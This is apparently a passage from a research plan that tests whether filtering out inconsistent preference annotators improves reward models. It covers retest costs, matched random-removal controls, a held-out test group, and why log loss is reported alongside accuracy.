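Two hundred annotators each compare 200 pairs of responses, with ten people judging each of 4,000 pairs. One or two weeks later, every annotator judges 40 of their pairs again, with the sides swapped on half. If all ten people who judged a pair repeat it, the researchers can estimate item reliability for 800 pairs. On 400 of those, the annotators also judge an equivalent wording, so the researchers can compare changes in judgment across wordings with changes on identical repeats.

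At $0.50 per judgment, the first round costs $20,000, the repeats $4,000 and the alternative wordings $2,000. To test the rule on annotators, the researchers train reward models on five versions of the data:

| Training data | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Every first answer | The baseline |
| First answers without annotators below the pass mark | Exclusion |
| First answers without the same number of annotators, chosen at random | The effect of having less data |
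| Every first answer, weighted by the annotator's consistency | Down-weighting |
| Every first answer plus 8,000 new judgments | What the money for repeats could have bought |

The last version matters because a developer could spend the $4,000 for a retest on 20% more labels instead. If those labels help more than filtering does, the filter isn't worth its cost, even if it beats the baseline.

The other two rules need the same comparisons, with random removal of items instead of people. Only 800 of the 4,000 pairs have a measured reliability, so removing some of them might have too small an effect to detect. The researchers could train on those 800 alone, which would make the effect larger but the reward models weaker.

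Researchers should set the pass mark before they see any results, and train each version with several random seeds. Every version should get the same number of training updates, so that a smaller dataset doesn't shorten training. Researchers should match the random removals to the exclusions by topic and repeat the removals with different draws.

The test set comes from another 100 people, whose answers are never used for training. Each compares 100 new pairs and repeats 40 of them, at a cost of $7,000 in total. The repeats show who would have failed the filter, but the test set includes everyone's answers, along with near-ties and contested pairs.

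Accuracy alone would not reveal overconfidence in a reward model. If people choose response A 60% of the time, a model that predicts 60% and one that predicts 90% are equally accurate, because both pick A. But their average losses are 0.67 and 0.98, and the second is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. The researchers should therefore report the loss on the test choices as well as the accuracy. They should also use each reward model to train a language model, and have the test group compare the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

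The results for annotators who fail the retest are the most informative. If they were guessing, no reward model could predict more than about half of their choices, whether or not its training data included such annotators. If a model trained on everyone predicts 58% of their choices and one trained without such annotators predicts 54%, the excluded answers contained valid signal.

That comparison needs enough people who fail. If one in five does, the test set has 2,000 of their judgments. If two models disagree on 10% of those, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, ignoring the fact that each person supplies many judgments. That is small enough to detect a four-point loss easily, but not a one-point loss. The researchers could invite more people and keep testing those who fail, since an exclusion rule would remove their preferences.
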